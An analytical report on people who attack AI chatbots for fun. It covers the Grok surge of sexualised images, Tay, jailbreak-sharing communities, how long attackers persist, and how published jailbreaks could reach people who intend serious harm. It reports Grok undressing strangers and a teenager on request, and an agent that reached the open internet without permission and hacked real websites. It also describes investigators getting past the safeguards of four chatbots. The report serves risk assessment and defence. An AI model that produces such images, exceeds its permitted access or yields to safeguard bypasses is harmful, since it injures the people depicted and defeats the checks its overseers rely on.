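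*Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), published in the New York Times, reports that Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's posts and more than 4.4 million in the nine days from 31 December to 8 January. The daily average rose about fourteenfold, from roughly 35,000 to 490,000. A reprint, *Musk's AI chatbot flooded X with millions of sexualised images in days*, puts the peak at nearly 600,000 images in a day.

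Counts of requests are less consistent. The Guardian published a count by the firm Peryton Intelligence in which requests peaked at 199,612 on 2 January. According to DW, Reuters reviewed ten minutes of public requests on the same day and found 102 attempts to have Grok undress people in photographs. That rate would give about 15,000 attempts in the day, less than a thirteenth of Peryton's figure. The ten minutes may not have been typical of the day, and the two counts may have covered different kinds of request or different shares of X's traffic. An assessor with only one of the counts could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

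For a third count, Genevieve Oh, who researches deepfakes (realistic fake images of real people), reviewed everything Grok's account posted over 24 hours. Bloomberg's *Musk's Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reports that she found about 6,700 sexualised images an hour, or some 160,000 in the day. TechSpot dates her count to 5 and 6 January and adds that the other leading websites for such images averaged a combined 79 an hour.

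This looks like imitation, since the reports describe no recruiting post like the one on 4chan. Bouchaud (2026), in *Grok Unleashed*, a report for the research group AI Forensics, collected 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January. Of these, 95.3% were replies, and in 97.5% of the replies the person calling on Grok hadn't written the original post. People were making their requests in other people's threads, where onlookers could see the requests and Grok's responses. In one thread, several users each asked Grok to alter the same teenager's picture in a different degrading way, and Grok complied every time.

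Musk's posts gave people something to imitate, but they can't account for all of the fourteenfold rise. The new feature had been out for only two of the nine days before the posts, and the nine days after included New Year, when many people had free time. But Conger and colleagues say that interest exploded on the day he posted, which suggests that the example mattered more than the feature alone.

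X limited image generation by Grok's public account to paying users on 8 January (Conger and colleagues) or 9 January (The Independent), a difference that time zones may explain. The number of images dropped significantly. On 14 January X also barred the account from showing real people in revealing clothing. Grok then ignored most requests for bikinis but still produced images of people in leotards and one-piece swimsuits, and users of its separate app and website could still make sexual images in private. The restrictions reduced users' audience more than their ability to make the images, so they should have discouraged people who were showing off more than people who wanted the pictures.

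Microsoft took its bot offline within a day, while X took more than a week to impose its first limit. X may have had less reason to hurry, since on 6 January its head of product announced the highest engagement in the company's history, without mentioning the images. An assessor shouldn't assume that an operator will want a crowd to leave.

### Why two estimates of the same images differ

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, also estimated how many of Grok's images were sexual, and its figure was two-thirds higher than the newspaper's.

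| | New York Times | Center for Countering Digital Hate |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 31 December to 8 January | From 29 December, for 11 days |
| All images in the period | 4.4 million | 4.6 million |
| Images examined | 525,000, from 1 to 7 January | A random sample of 20,000 |
| People counted | Women | Women, men and children |
| Sexualised share | At least 41% | 65% |
| Estimated sexualised images | 1.8 million | 3.0 million |

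Sampling error can't explain the gap. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that the Center classed 12,995 of its 20,000 sampled images (65%) as sexualised, and the margin of error on a sample that size is under one percentage point. The difference in dates also explains little. The Center's total was 4.6 million images, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, and 65% of the newspaper's 4.4 million would still be nearly 2.9 million.

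Most of the gap must come from differences in whom each group counted and what it called sexual. Bouchaud found that women made up 81% of the people whom Grok showed in minimal clothing. If the same was true of the Center's sexualised images, about 53% of all images were sexualised pictures of women, and the newspaper's decision to leave out men would account for about half of the 24-point difference. The rest probably reflects the newspaper's stricter standard. The Center counted anyone in underwear or swimwear. Conger and colleagues used one AI model to find the women and another to judge whether the image was sexual, checked a selection by hand, and called the result conservative. Musk's own bikini picture would have counted under the Center's definition but not under the newspaper's.

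Neither estimate measures consent. The Center didn't look at the requests, so it couldn't tell whether a photograph was already sexual before Grok edited it, as *Asking Grok to delete fake nudes may force victims to sue* points out. Some of the people pictured had also invited the attention. esports.gg's *How "Hey Grok" turned X's AI into a sexualized free-for-all* describes influencers who joined the trend to gain viewers. A post by one of them drew 30 million impressions on 2 January alone.

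The Center's most alarming figure, about 23,000 sexualised images of children, was extrapolated from 101 images in the sample. Given sampling error alone, the true number could be between about 19,000 and 28,000. Mistakes in judging age from a picture add further uncertainty.

### Were these users adversaries?

Most of the people who used Grok this way probably weren't recreational adversaries, because Grok had few safeguards to beat. AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (2026) describes a lawsuit in which the state of Virginia quotes published instructions that told Grok to "assume good intent", and marketing that promised answers to "spicy questions". X's stated rules did forbid nonconsensual nudity, but someone who got such an image on the first request hadn't tried to defeat a safeguard.

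The second reason is that the picture usually had a victim. Only 6% of the images Bouchaud examined showed recognisable public figures, which suggests that most of the others showed ordinary users or minor influencers. Someone who has the bot undress a stranger's picture in front of that stranger's followers is using the output against a person, like the teenager with the humiliating picture of a classmate.

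The crowd around Tay fits the definition better, since many of its members wanted to make a famous company's bot say forbidden things and had no other use for what it said. Hammond thought Tay was repeating people who had "decided to see what would happen". But some of those posting were probably committed racists who wanted a new way to spread their views, and others used Tay to target real people such as Quinn.

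These studies don't show how many of Grok's users were playing, because they examined images and requests without asking anyone why they made them. CIR's *Grok'd* analysed 1,625 requests and found that 72% concerned images of women, but it had collected only abusive requests, so it can't show how common abuse was. About a third of the images in the Center's sample weren't sexual, and these may include a lot of harmless play, along with some images that were cruel in other ways.

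Bouchaud's data give a rough upper limit on the number of people. In that sample, 8,500 users had requested 20,000 images, or about 2.4 each. At the same rate, 4.4 million images would take about 1.9 million users. The true number is probably lower, because a partial sample misses many of the images each person made. If even a fraction of these people were added to a count of attackers, they would outnumber everyone else in it, and the count would mostly reflect what people do when nothing stops them. Virginia alleges that some users later traded jailbreaks to get round the limits Grok did have. Those users are better candidates for the count, though some presumably just wanted the pictures.

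### What regulators and courts have found

The dispute over Tay's design resumed with Grok, this time in court. Musk's companies have largely blamed users. In July 2026, xAI (now SpaceX Super Intelligence) sued a user for the first time (Stanciuc, 2026, *xAI's first lawsuit against a user*). It accused a South Carolina man of using Grok to generate child sexual abuse material. By late November, the company had brought at least three such cases, and it said it adjusts its protections as abusers change tactics.

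The decisions so far put the responsibility on the operator. In March 2026 the District Court of Amsterdam banned X and xAI from generating or distributing images that undress Dutch residents without their consent, with a penalty of €100,000 a day, up to €10 million, for violations. The companies pointed to their new safeguards, but the organisation suing them produced screenshots showing that users could still make such images (Golunova, 2026, *The Amsterdam District Court issued an immediate ban on Grok-generated sexual deepfakes*). The court held that the companies had to prevent unlawful output even though users write the requests.

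In June the Privacy Commissioner of Canada (2026) found that X and xAI had broken federal privacy law by launching the image tool without proper safeguards. The commissioner recommended that X suspend Grok until the safeguards were in place, according to JURIST's *Canada privacy watchdog says Grok generates explicit deepfakes without users' valid consent* (2026), but cannot force the company to do so. The companies dispute the findings.

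Other cases are unresolved. Ofcom, the British regulator, opened an investigation on 12 January and narrowed it in October to X's duties over illegal content, but has not yet reached a finding (*Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*, 2026). Virginia and Oregon sued in November under consumer protection law. Virginia's attorney general alleges that weak safeguards were "not a failure but a feature".

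A European Commission investigation was also still open in early December. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, studied the yearly risk reports that X has to publish under that law. None of the three reports mentioned Grok as a risk, and one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a low risk while calling the area "highly adversarial". She argues that platforms shouldn't be allowed to leave out a service they have built into their own. X would have had to include Grok in its assessments before it could decide how to count the people attacking it.

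### How bursts end, and bots that drew no crowd

In both cases the crowd grew faster than most companies' review cycles. Tay was public for less than a day, and Grok's output multiplied within days. An operator that counts attacks once a week would have missed the first burst and seen the second only near its peak. Counts from the ordinary week before would not have predicted either burst, because much of each crowd was responding to something new, such as a post on 4chan or a picture from the platform's owner. Experiments on how trolling spreads from one commenter to the next are consistent with this.

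Neither case shows how long a burst lasts if nobody intervenes. Microsoft switched Tay off while people were still attacking it, and X restricted Grok after nine days. The request count peaked on 2 January, so interest may already have been fading, but Oh's figure from three days later was still very high, and the two measure different things.

A larger problem is that Tay and Grok are famous because crowds turned on them. Microsoft had released similar bots in China and Japan without seeing a similar attack, according to BuzzFeed News. The Chinese bot, XiaoIce, had 40 million users. The comparison is imperfect because XiaoIce operated in another language and on other platforms, but an assessor who had studied only Tay would have badly overestimated the danger to it. The AI Incident Database, a public archive of AI failures, includes press reports about Tay. A bot that drew little attention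 at launch wouldn't belong there, and a company whose bot withstood a raid may never tell anyone.

The famous cases therefore show how bad a burst can get, but not how often bursts happen. To estimate that, an assessor would have to list public bots as they launch, before anyone knows which will attract a crowd, and follow all of them for the same length of time. The list would need to be fairly long, because even if none of 60 bots had a burst in its first month, the chance of one in a new bot's first month could still be as high as about 5%.

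## How long they keep trying and what makes them stop

When one person loses interest in attacking a chatbot, attacks may continue at the same rate because somebody else may start the next day. Persistence therefore depends on both how long each person stays active and whether new attackers replace those who leave.

### Arrivals and length of stay

In a population that is neither growing nor shrinking, a simple relation connects the two parts:

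**active pool = arrivals per week × average weeks of stay**

If 10,000 people start attacking a model each week and stay for three weeks on average, 30,000 are active at any time. About 520,000 people would start over a year, but a developer that counted active accounts in January and again in December might see no change. Multiplying weekly arrivals by average stay doesn't give the number of active people during a burst like the one around Grok, when people arrive much faster than others leave.

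An average stay of three weeks can also describe very different populations. In the table below, both have 10,000 arrivals a week.

| | Everyone stays 3 weeks | 95% stay 1 week, 5% stay 41 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Average stay of people who start | 3 weeks | 3 weeks |
| Active pool | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| Active people who stay 41 weeks | None | 20,500 |
| Average total stay of people active today | 3 weeks | 28 weeks |
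| Still active ten weeks after arrivals stop | None | 15,500 |

In the right-hand column, one group makes up 5% of the people who start but more than two-thirds of those active at any given time. If a campaign deterred every newcomer, it would still take most of a year for all the existing attackers to stop.

The 28-week figure shows why interviews with current attackers can mislead. Someone who stays 41 weeks is 41 times as likely to be active on the day of an interview as someone who stays one week. Inie and colleagues found their interviewees through the most active posters, so they probably spoke mostly to people who stay a long time.

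A developer can avoid this bias by following people from their first attempt. Some will have started too recently to show how long they'll last, so the usual method is a Kaplan-Meier estimate, which multiplies together the share of people who keep trying through each week. Suppose 1,000 people start and 600 stop in the first week. Of the 400 left, 100 joined too recently to have a full second week of data. If 90 of the other 300 stop during that week, the estimated share still active after two weeks is 0.4 × 0.7, or 28%. Dividing the 210 people known to be active by the original 1,000 would give 21%.

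### Records of people who attack chatbots

The best-known data on duration are old, dating from ChatGPT's first year. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, collected 1,405 jailbreaks that people had shared on Reddit, Discord and websites between December 2022 and December 2023. Of the 803 accounts that shared them, 632 (79%) did so only once. Just 28 accounts (3.5%) kept sharing jailbreaks for more than 100 days, but together they shared roughly 18% of the total, about nine each. The busiest account shared 36 over 250 days and moved quickly to newer models.

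These figures probably understate how long people stay. Anyone who started in October 2023 couldn't have reached 100 days by the end of the year, and someone who posted once may have gone on attacking in private. Shen and colleagues report 131 "communities", which are clusters of similar jailbreaks rather than groups of people. The 11 largest clusters circulated for about 208 days and involved about 24 accounts each, while small ones lasted about 42 days and involved two. A popular jailbreak could therefore keep circulating long after most of the people who shared it had stopped posting.

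*Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026), a newer and much larger record, found that 89,346 people had posted on Reddit's main ChatGPT forum and that the typical person had posted once. Throughout the forum's life, about half of each day's posts came from people who had never posted there before. Only 32 people had written more than 50 posts. Most of the forum's posts had nothing to do with jailbreaks, but they show how a busy forum can depend on a constant supply of newcomers. In the Gray Swan contest, by contrast, 50 people did most of the work, perhaps because prizes rewarded long effort.

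People who arrive because of a burst of publicity may leave sooner than others. *Effects of Algorithmic Visibility on Conspiracy Communities* (2025) used the Kaplan-Meier method to estimate how long users stayed on a Reddit conspiracy forum that drew sudden attention after the death of Jeffrey Epstein, the financier charged with sex trafficking. Users who joined after his death left much sooner than those who had joined after his arrest. If people who attack chatbots behave similarly, an assessor shouldn't multiply a surge of arrivals by the ordinary length of stay. Suppose people ordinarily stay for three weeks, and weekly arrivals rise from 10,000 to 40,000, but the extra 30,000 people stay for only one week. The active pool would then be 60,000, not 120,000.

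Better safeguards don't seem to have stopped people from trying to jailbreak models. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025) found that newer models gave less toxic answers while users' attempts remained stable. Users' jailbreaks were also not much more complex than ordinary conversations, which is evidence against the idea that most attackers respond to each fix with a more elaborate attack. But a stable number of attempts could come from the same people continuing or from new people replacing them.

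### Young hackers

Researchers have followed young hackers for longer than people who attack AI models, and the motives look similar. According to long extracts in Pinsent Masons' *Availability of hacking tools encouraging cyber crime, says NCA report*, the National Crime Agency's *Pathways Into Cyber Crime* (2017) lists completing a challenge, a sense of accomplishment and proving oneself to peers as motives. The report drew on earlier research and interviews with British offenders, though the agency warned that it had interviewed relatively few people. Most hackers (61%) had started before they were 16, and only a few of those who began with low-level offences became highly skilled. The agency's *Youth Pathways into Cyber Crime in the UK* (2022) found much the same motives, and reported that 8 of 67 young people involved in one common kind of attack had gone on to more serious computer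 crime.

The clearest evidence that individuals stop while the group persists comes from a survey that questioned the same teenagers twice. *Cyber offending predictors and pathways in middle adolescence* (Maras, Sweiry and colleagues, 2024) used data on 13,277 young people in the UK. At 14, 5.6% reported hacking an account or spreading a virus. At 17, 3.8% did, but only 1.1% reported it at both ages. So the group shrank by about a third, about 80% of those who reported hacking at 14 didn't at 17, and about 70% of those who reported it at 17 hadn't at 14. Because the interviews were three years apart, they can't show whether a typical person hacked for a weekend or for two years.

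Frequent hackers were also a small minority in *Intention to hack?*, a 2021 survey of 3,985 people aged 16 to 19 in nine European countries. 16% of respondents had hacked at some time, and about 2% did so often or very often.

Every year, a new group of students becomes old enough to try hacking. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, analysed 215 insider data breaches in education between January 2022 and August 2024. The ICO's *Insider threat of students leading to increasing number of cyber attacks* (2025) attributes 57% of them to students. About half of the students' breaches involved stolen login details, which some students had guessed or found on bits of paper. Only 5% of all the breaches required sophisticated techniques. The ICO lists dares, notoriety, money, revenge and rivalries among young hackers' motives. In one case, three pupils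 aged 15 or 16 broke into a system holding data on more than 1,400 students and said they had wanted to test their skills.

The breach reports don't show how long any pupil kept hacking, and they leave out breaches that schools never noticed. They do suggest that a population of beginners with very little skill can last for years, as long as there are easy targets.

### When the fun wears off

Boredom can make people stop as well as start. *Cybercrime is (often) boring*, by Collier, Clayton and colleagues, draws on eleven interview sessions with people who ran "booters" and a search of a large archive of posts from hacking forums and chat channels. Booters are websites that rent out denial-of-service attacks, which flood a target with internet traffic until it goes offline.

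The administrators spent most of their time on repairs, complaints and other chores. This work could be attractive at first because they could do it while playing video games, but other hackers gave them little credit for it. One administrator lost all motivation after almost a year and complained that the work "wasn't challenging enough at all". *Cybercrime is (still) (often) boring*, a later summary on Light Blue Touchpaper, a blog by Cambridge security researchers, concludes that people leave cybercrime communities far more often through burnout than through the courts.

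Running a booter is a paid job with customers, so hobbyists who get bored of attacking chatbots can quit more easily and should tend to stop sooner. But a booter administrator does the same chores every week, while hobbyists get a new puzzle whenever a company releases a model, which may keep them interested. The most prolific account in Shen and colleagues' data did carry on in this way. We can't tell from Grosse and Ebert's survey which effect is stronger, because it counted anyone who had ever tried to get past a refusal, however long ago. The rates were higher among very recent and very long-standing chatbot users, which could mean that some people try early and stop while others carry on for years, but other explanations are possible.

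### Bans and closures

A ban stops someone only if they don't open another account. Studies of chatbot bans would have to link accounts to people, which is difficult, so the market for booters, which are denial-of-service attacks sold as a service, offers better evidence for now. Booter customers are often young, unskilled and involved in online gaming, and they typically pay $10 to $20 for a month's subscription. They aren't recreational adversaries, though, because they use the attacks against other people.

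In *Booting the Booters*, Collier, Thomas and colleagues (2019) used decoy machines to count attacks; booters unknowingly relayed their traffic through these machines. The researchers modelled the normal trend and seasonal pattern in weekly counts from June 2016 to April 2019, then looked for periods when attacks fell well below the expected level.

| Event | Change in attacks worldwide | Duration |
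|---|---|---|
| A large hacking forum closes its booter section, October 2016 | −30% | 13 weeks |
| Sentencing of a man linked to the vDOS booter, December 2017 | −24% | 3 weeks |
| Police take down the Webstresser booter, April 2018 | −21% | 3 weeks |
| Sentencing of an author of the Mirai attack software and other actions, October 2018 | −40% | 8 weeks |
| FBI arrests three operators and seizes 15 web addresses, December 2018 | −32% | 10 weeks |

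The table makes police action look more reliable than it was, because the researchers began with the falls in attacks and matched them to events. Other arrests and sentences in the same period produced no clear fall, and the paper concludes that publicised court cases had no consistent effect. Broad disruption worked for longer than removing a single website, but the market still recovered. Later operations had similar or weaker results. Attacks fell by 20–40% for about six weeks after a wave of takedowns in December 2022, but another wave in May 2023 had almost no effect, according to Light Blue Touchpaper's *Taking Down Booters*.

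For a chatbot developer, the closest equivalent to the forum closure would be the loss of a popular place for sharing jailbreaks. That might reduce both how many people start and how long they continue, because newcomers learn there and regulars go there to impress others. Some would move elsewhere, as some did after 2016, when a replacement forum for booters attracted almost 800 members.

### Legal warnings

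From late December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency bought Google adverts that appeared when people in the UK searched for booters. The adverts warned that denial-of-service attacks were illegal. They targeted people who might be about to buy their first attack, so they should mainly have affected how many people started.

Collier and colleagues compared attacks on targets in the UK with attacks on targets in the US, where nobody saw the adverts. They assumed that most attackers choose victims in their own country, which is plausible for quarrels between gamers. During 2017 the fitted trend had a slope of 3.2 in the UK and 5.3 in the US. While the adverts ran, the slope increased to 6.8 in the US and fell to −0.1 in the UK, which means that UK attacks had stopped growing. Growth in the UK resumed with a large spike after August 2018, about two months after the adverts ended.

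This is good evidence for a cheap intervention, although the agency ran the adverts in only one country and didn't choose it at random. The vDOS sentencing in Britain came just before the adverts began, but the fall in attacks linked to it lasted only three weeks there. Unlike in Britain, attacks kept rising in France, Germany, the Netherlands, Russia and Poland until April 2018.

It's less clear that a similar warning would work on people who attack chatbots. The National Crime Agency found in 2022 that some young people didn't know booters were illegal, so the adverts gave them new information. Someone a chatbot has just refused already knows the request breaks a rule, and getting a chatbot to swear is rarely a crime. A warning may work better if it makes a penalty seem close. Offenders interviewed for the 2017 report said they hadn't thought about the police until someone they knew or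 had heard of was arrested.

Personal contact with the police looks more effective, but the evidence is hard to interpret. The National Crime Agency's *Cyber Prevent* (2026) evaluates 1,041 people referred to a programme that steers them away from cybercrime. Six of them (0.6%) had a proven further offence under Britain's computer misuse law. The agency compares this with the 1.1% of teenagers who reported hacking at both 14 and 17, and describes the reoffending rate as about half that benchmark.

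That benchmark is a share of all teenagers, most of whom had never hacked. Among those who had hacked at 14, the figure is about 20%. But the 20% comes from teenagers' own survey answers, while the 0.6% counts only offences the authorities detected and proved. Neither comparison can show how many people the programme stopped. The National Crime Agency acknowledges that the measures differ and makes no causal claim, since it had no control group.

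### Prizes and legitimate contests

Contests could give people the same challenge without the harm. The National Crime Agency recommends them for young hackers. It reports that most people who gave feedback after one such event, in December 2020, said they understood the law better, but whether they hacked less afterwards is unknown. BBC's *Free hacking tools 'help young into cyber-crime'* reports that the agency also thought mentors, role models and positive opportunities could deter people.

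The argument against contests is that they may recruit and train attackers. Turnout at public challenges suggests that larger prizes attract more entrants, some of whom might never have attacked a model otherwise. A contestant who learns to beat one company's safeguards for a prize could later attack another's for fun. Similarly, the National Crime Agency thinks it likely that young people who learn to code by modifying games can use the same skills to build criminal tools.

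A bounty can reduce risk even if it increases the number of attacks, because it changes what people do with their discoveries. Suppose 20 people a year each find a universal jailbreak for a model and half of them publish, so ten jailbreaks become public. Suppose a bounty then raises the number of finders to 30, but only a fifth publish and the rest report privately to the developer, so six become public. With 50% more finders, the bounty reduces publication if the share who publish falls by more than a third.

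Money won't persuade everyone. The iPhone jailbreaker who wanted to reach as many people as possible would gain little from a bounty that required secrecy. A public leaderboard, or permission to publish once the flaw is fixed, might appeal to him more than a larger bounty.

### Whether barriers deter or attract

The same police action can deter some people and provoke others. After Dutch police led the takedown of Webstresser, attacks on the Netherlands rose by 146% for four weeks. Collier and colleagues presume that these were reprisals. The Netherlands normally received only about 3% of attacks, so the increase added about 4% to the world total. The overall fall of 21% was much larger, so the action deterred more attacks than it provoked, at least for three weeks.

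Crackdowns may also make those who remain more loyal. The blog post *How cybercrime has become boring work* quotes a warning from an early version of the boredom study that crackdowns can "unite communities" through a shared sense of persecution. Finding ways round bans and takedowns was also one of the few chances to be creative for the administrators whom Collier and colleagues interviewed.

Yet the same research supports repeated takedowns. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Cybercrime is (often) boring* (2020) argues that the tedium of rebuilding a website again and again may push bored administrators towards burnout. It also warns that describing cybercrime as sophisticated and exciting may glamorise it. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether a barrier is tedious, like a two-day wait for a new account, or a puzzle, like a safeguard that a press release calls unbreakable. Solving that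 puzzle may also bring fame.

A safeguard can make attackers give up sooner but also attract more of them. If a well-publicised safeguard cut the average time attackers keep trying from 3 weeks to 1.5, but doubled the number of new attackers from 10,000 to 20,000 a week, there would still be 30,000 active at any time. A developer that tracked only its existing attackers would wrongly conclude that the safeguard had halved that number.

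Measuring how long attackers stay and how many new ones arrive takes two experiments. In the first, the developer could randomly give people it catches attacking a plain refusal, a warning or an invitation to a bounty programme, then count how many attack again within eight weeks, including from new accounts it can link to them. News of a bounty or a tougher safeguard also reaches people who have never attacked, whom this experiment would miss. To measure the effect on them, the developer could advertise in some countries before others, as the British police in effect did, and compare the number of first-time attackers.

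## How an attack made for fun leads to serious harm

Most jailbreaks made for fun lead to nothing more than a screenshot. One leads to serious harm only if the output itself injures someone, an experiment escapes its author's control, or a person who intends harm uses the jailbreak. The last route, called spillover, matters most to a risk estimate because a player who would never hurt anyone can still supply a jailbreak to someone who would.

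### Harm from the output itself

The people who had Grok undress strangers in photographs harmed those strangers as soon as the images appeared. Text can also cause injury. For example, a player could coax a chatbot into recommending a dangerous dose of a painkiller and post the screenshot as a joke, and someone who takes it seriously might follow the advice. This kind of harm should grow roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, because each output can only hurt the people it reaches.

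Some outputs are dangerous no matter who gets them. Someone attacking a model for fun might get it to find an unknown flaw in software that runs on millions of computers, then post the flaw to show off. Repairing the model's safeguards afterward wouldn't help, because criminals would already have the information they needed to exploit the flaw.

### The Morris worm

On 2 November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself from computer to computer across the early internet. It didn't delete or steal anything. The federal appeals court that upheld his conviction in 1991 said his goal was to show how poor the network's security was.

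Morris had meant the program to go unnoticed. Before installing itself on a machine, it checked whether a copy was already running there. Administrators could have kept it out by faking a positive result, so he made it install itself regardless one time in seven. He badly underestimated how often the program would check. A machine checked 70 times in an evening would have ended up with about ten unwanted copies, and computers across the country slowed to a halt. Morris and a friend sent an anonymous message explaining how to stop the program, but the network was so clogged that it arrived too late.

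The commonly cited figure of 6,000 infected computers comes from a guess that the program reached a tenth of the about 60,000 then connected. The court estimated that dealing with the program cost between $200 and more than $53,000 per site. Morris got three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050.

He may not have been strictly a recreational adversary, since he seems to have wanted to make a point. But once the program was running, his intentions had no effect on the damage. An agent with tools can get out of its user's control in the same way, whereas a chatbot's answer in a private window does nothing until a person acts on it.

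Professionals have already lost control of such agents. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), a blog review of the company's August 2026 report, describes tests in which Anthropic's AI had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic noticed only when it went back over its records. Someone running a jailbroken agent at home for fun would probably watch it less closely than Anthropic did.

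### The spillover argument

The case for worrying about published jailbreaks has five premises:

1. A crowd of people searches for jailbreaks.
2. Some of them find universal ones.
3. Some of the finders publish.
4. People who intend serious harm can use what they publish.
5. They do so before the developer repairs the model.

If any one of these nearly always fails, a million attackers add little more risk than ten. Much of the evidence comes from Anthropic and concerns biological weapons. The company has an interest in concluding that its safeguards work, but it has also published details that count against them.

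### Who searches, and what they find

The surveys and contests leave little doubt that many people attack AI models for fun. The objection is that most of them aren't seeking help that could cause serious harm. A person who wants a chatbot to swear isn't testing the classifiers that guard against biological weapons, and the wording that works may fail completely against those classifiers. The relevant group is the much smaller one that attacks the strongest safeguards.

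Those safeguards do attract attackers. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model with unusually strict safeguards, on 9 June 2026. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, an AI hacker claimed to have jailbroken it shortly afterwards, and Anthropic replied that this wasn't a real jailbreak.

The two sides may have meant different things by "jailbreak". Anthropic is most concerned about "highly effective universal jailbreaks", which extract detailed, accurate and comprehensive information for most questions in a domain. A player who wants an audience needs only one forbidden answer. By the stricter standard, successes against the best safeguards are rare. Three days after the launch, Anthropic said that government, private and internal testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic's *Next-generation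 Constitutional Classifiers* also reports none against a newer version of the company's classifiers.

Earlier versions did worse. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), which describes the safeguards introduced with Claude Opus 4, acknowledges that testers had found a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) adds that more were found later, though in limited testing most seemed to make the model's answers worse, sometimes substantially.

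Most models have no such classifiers, and the February report says that many highly effective universal jailbreaks for these models are already widely known. So the premise that crowds find universal jailbreaks is clearly true for most models, though it is doubtful for the best-guarded ones.

### Whether the finders publish

Inie et al. and Shen et al. both found many people who share jailbreaks openly. The best contrary evidence comes from Anthropic, which learned of no publicly known universal jailbreak against its upgraded classifiers between May 2025 and February 2026. The firms it pays to watch forums and black markets found none in private spaces either, though Anthropic concedes that they may not have got into the right ones.

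Anthropic counts a jailbreak as publicly known if a person can readily find it by searching the internet for terms like "jailbreak". A jailbreak shared among 300 members of an invitation-only chat server wouldn't count, although a patient person with bad intentions could probably get an invitation.

The bounty may also explain part of the silence. Anthropic pays up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak and requires participants to sign a nondisclosure agreement, so the few people who can beat the classifiers have a good reason to report privately. The bounty is working, but that doesn't show that finders would stay quiet if the payments shrank or a buyer offered more. Anthropic says it looks for signs that universal jailbreaks are worth more than it pays.

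### Whether a public jailbreak changes anything

People who intend serious harm use AI models. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including attempts at biological misuse and weapons development. Only one of the operations involved its Fable or Mythos-class models. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reports that, according to authorities, gunmen in Florida and Canada used AI to plan mass shootings. These cases don't show that the people involved borrowed anything from hobbyists, and this is the weakest point in the evidence for spillover.

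A sceptic can go further and argue that people planning serious harm don't need other people's jailbreaks, because someone prepared to spend months on an attack can surely spend ten hours finding their own. On this view, a public jailbreak saves them a day's work and changes little.

In spring 2026, investigators from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress, posed as ordinary users of Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini. GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026) reports that all four produced usable plans, two for bombings and two for attacks on the electrical grid. Each platform's safeguards reacted, for instance by refusing or suspending the account, but the investigators got past them every time. Each platform took less than 12 hours. The investigators checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with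 experts.

The investigators tested each platform only once, as ABC News notes, and the companies say they have since strengthened their safeguards. More importantly, the investigators used "common safeguard-bypassing techniques", which other people had already found and spread. Twelve hours is therefore an upper limit on how long the job takes with public knowledge, but it doesn't show how long the job would take without it. To measure the difference, a test would have to compare people allowed to use published jailbreaks with people who aren't.

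Anthropic also didn't build its strongest classifiers to block help with bombs or attacks on power grids. Most people seem to have almost no chance of getting past those classifiers in ten hours. The company's public challenge produced one universal jailbreak in about 3,700 hours, or one for every 370 ten-hour sessions. Even that average overstates a novice's chances, since a novice lacks the winners' skill and might fail after a thousand hours.

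The sceptic is thus right only about weak safeguards. Suppose there are 50 novice actors. If 45 of them can get past a weakly guarded model unaided and a public jailbreak raises this to 49, the jailbreak has added four. If only one can get past a strongly guarded model unaided and the jailbreak raises this to 40, it has added 39. Even four may be an overestimate for some models, because a jailbreak adds nothing where the model never refuses. The Center for Countering Digital Hate and CNN tested ten popular chatbots in late 2025 with accounts posing as 13-year-old boys, and found that eight would help plan violent attacks, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*.

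An attacker who gets past the safeguards can still fail. In a trial that Anthropic describes, participants had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with internet access alone scored 25% on average, and those who also had Claude Opus 4 with its safeguards removed scored 63%, but every participant's plan contained critical failures. This is roughly how much a perfect jailbreak would have helped an attacker in 2025. Newer models are more capable, and Anthropic didn't repeat the trial for Claude Opus 4.6, its best model when it published the February report.

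### The time before a repair

In 2025 Anthropic aimed to reinforce its classifiers against a newly discovered jailbreak within "days to weeks". The February 2026 report states that repairs took longer than the company had hoped, but not how long. Testers had reported these jailbreaks privately, so the delay didn't leave a public one in circulation. But it suggests that the company would have struggled to meet its target if someone had posted one.

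The company had predicted that highly effective public jailbreaks would be available on 10 to 20% of days, or fewer. It considered this tolerable because it expects a non-expert to need dozens of answers over weeks or months, and to face long gaps when the jailbreak has stopped working.

That reasoning is debatable, because at the predicted rate someone working for six months would have 18 to 36 days of access, and a person can send dozens of questions in an afternoon and save the answers. The gaps between periods of access matter only if later questions depend on the results of earlier steps, as they might when a laboratory procedure fails for no obvious reason. Anthropic acknowledges that it can't be confident about this, and that it would have less faith in its safeguards if short sessions turned out to help a lot. It knew of no such public jailbreak in the six months or more before the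 report, which was better than it had predicted.

### Which attackers developers count

Anthropic comes close to endorsing the spillover argument. In its February report, it lists several ways someone might get lasting help with a weapon, and considers using a publicly known universal jailbreak the most likely. It thinks attackers are less likely to find a jailbreak on their own, buy one, exploit a trusted customer's exemption or steal the model.

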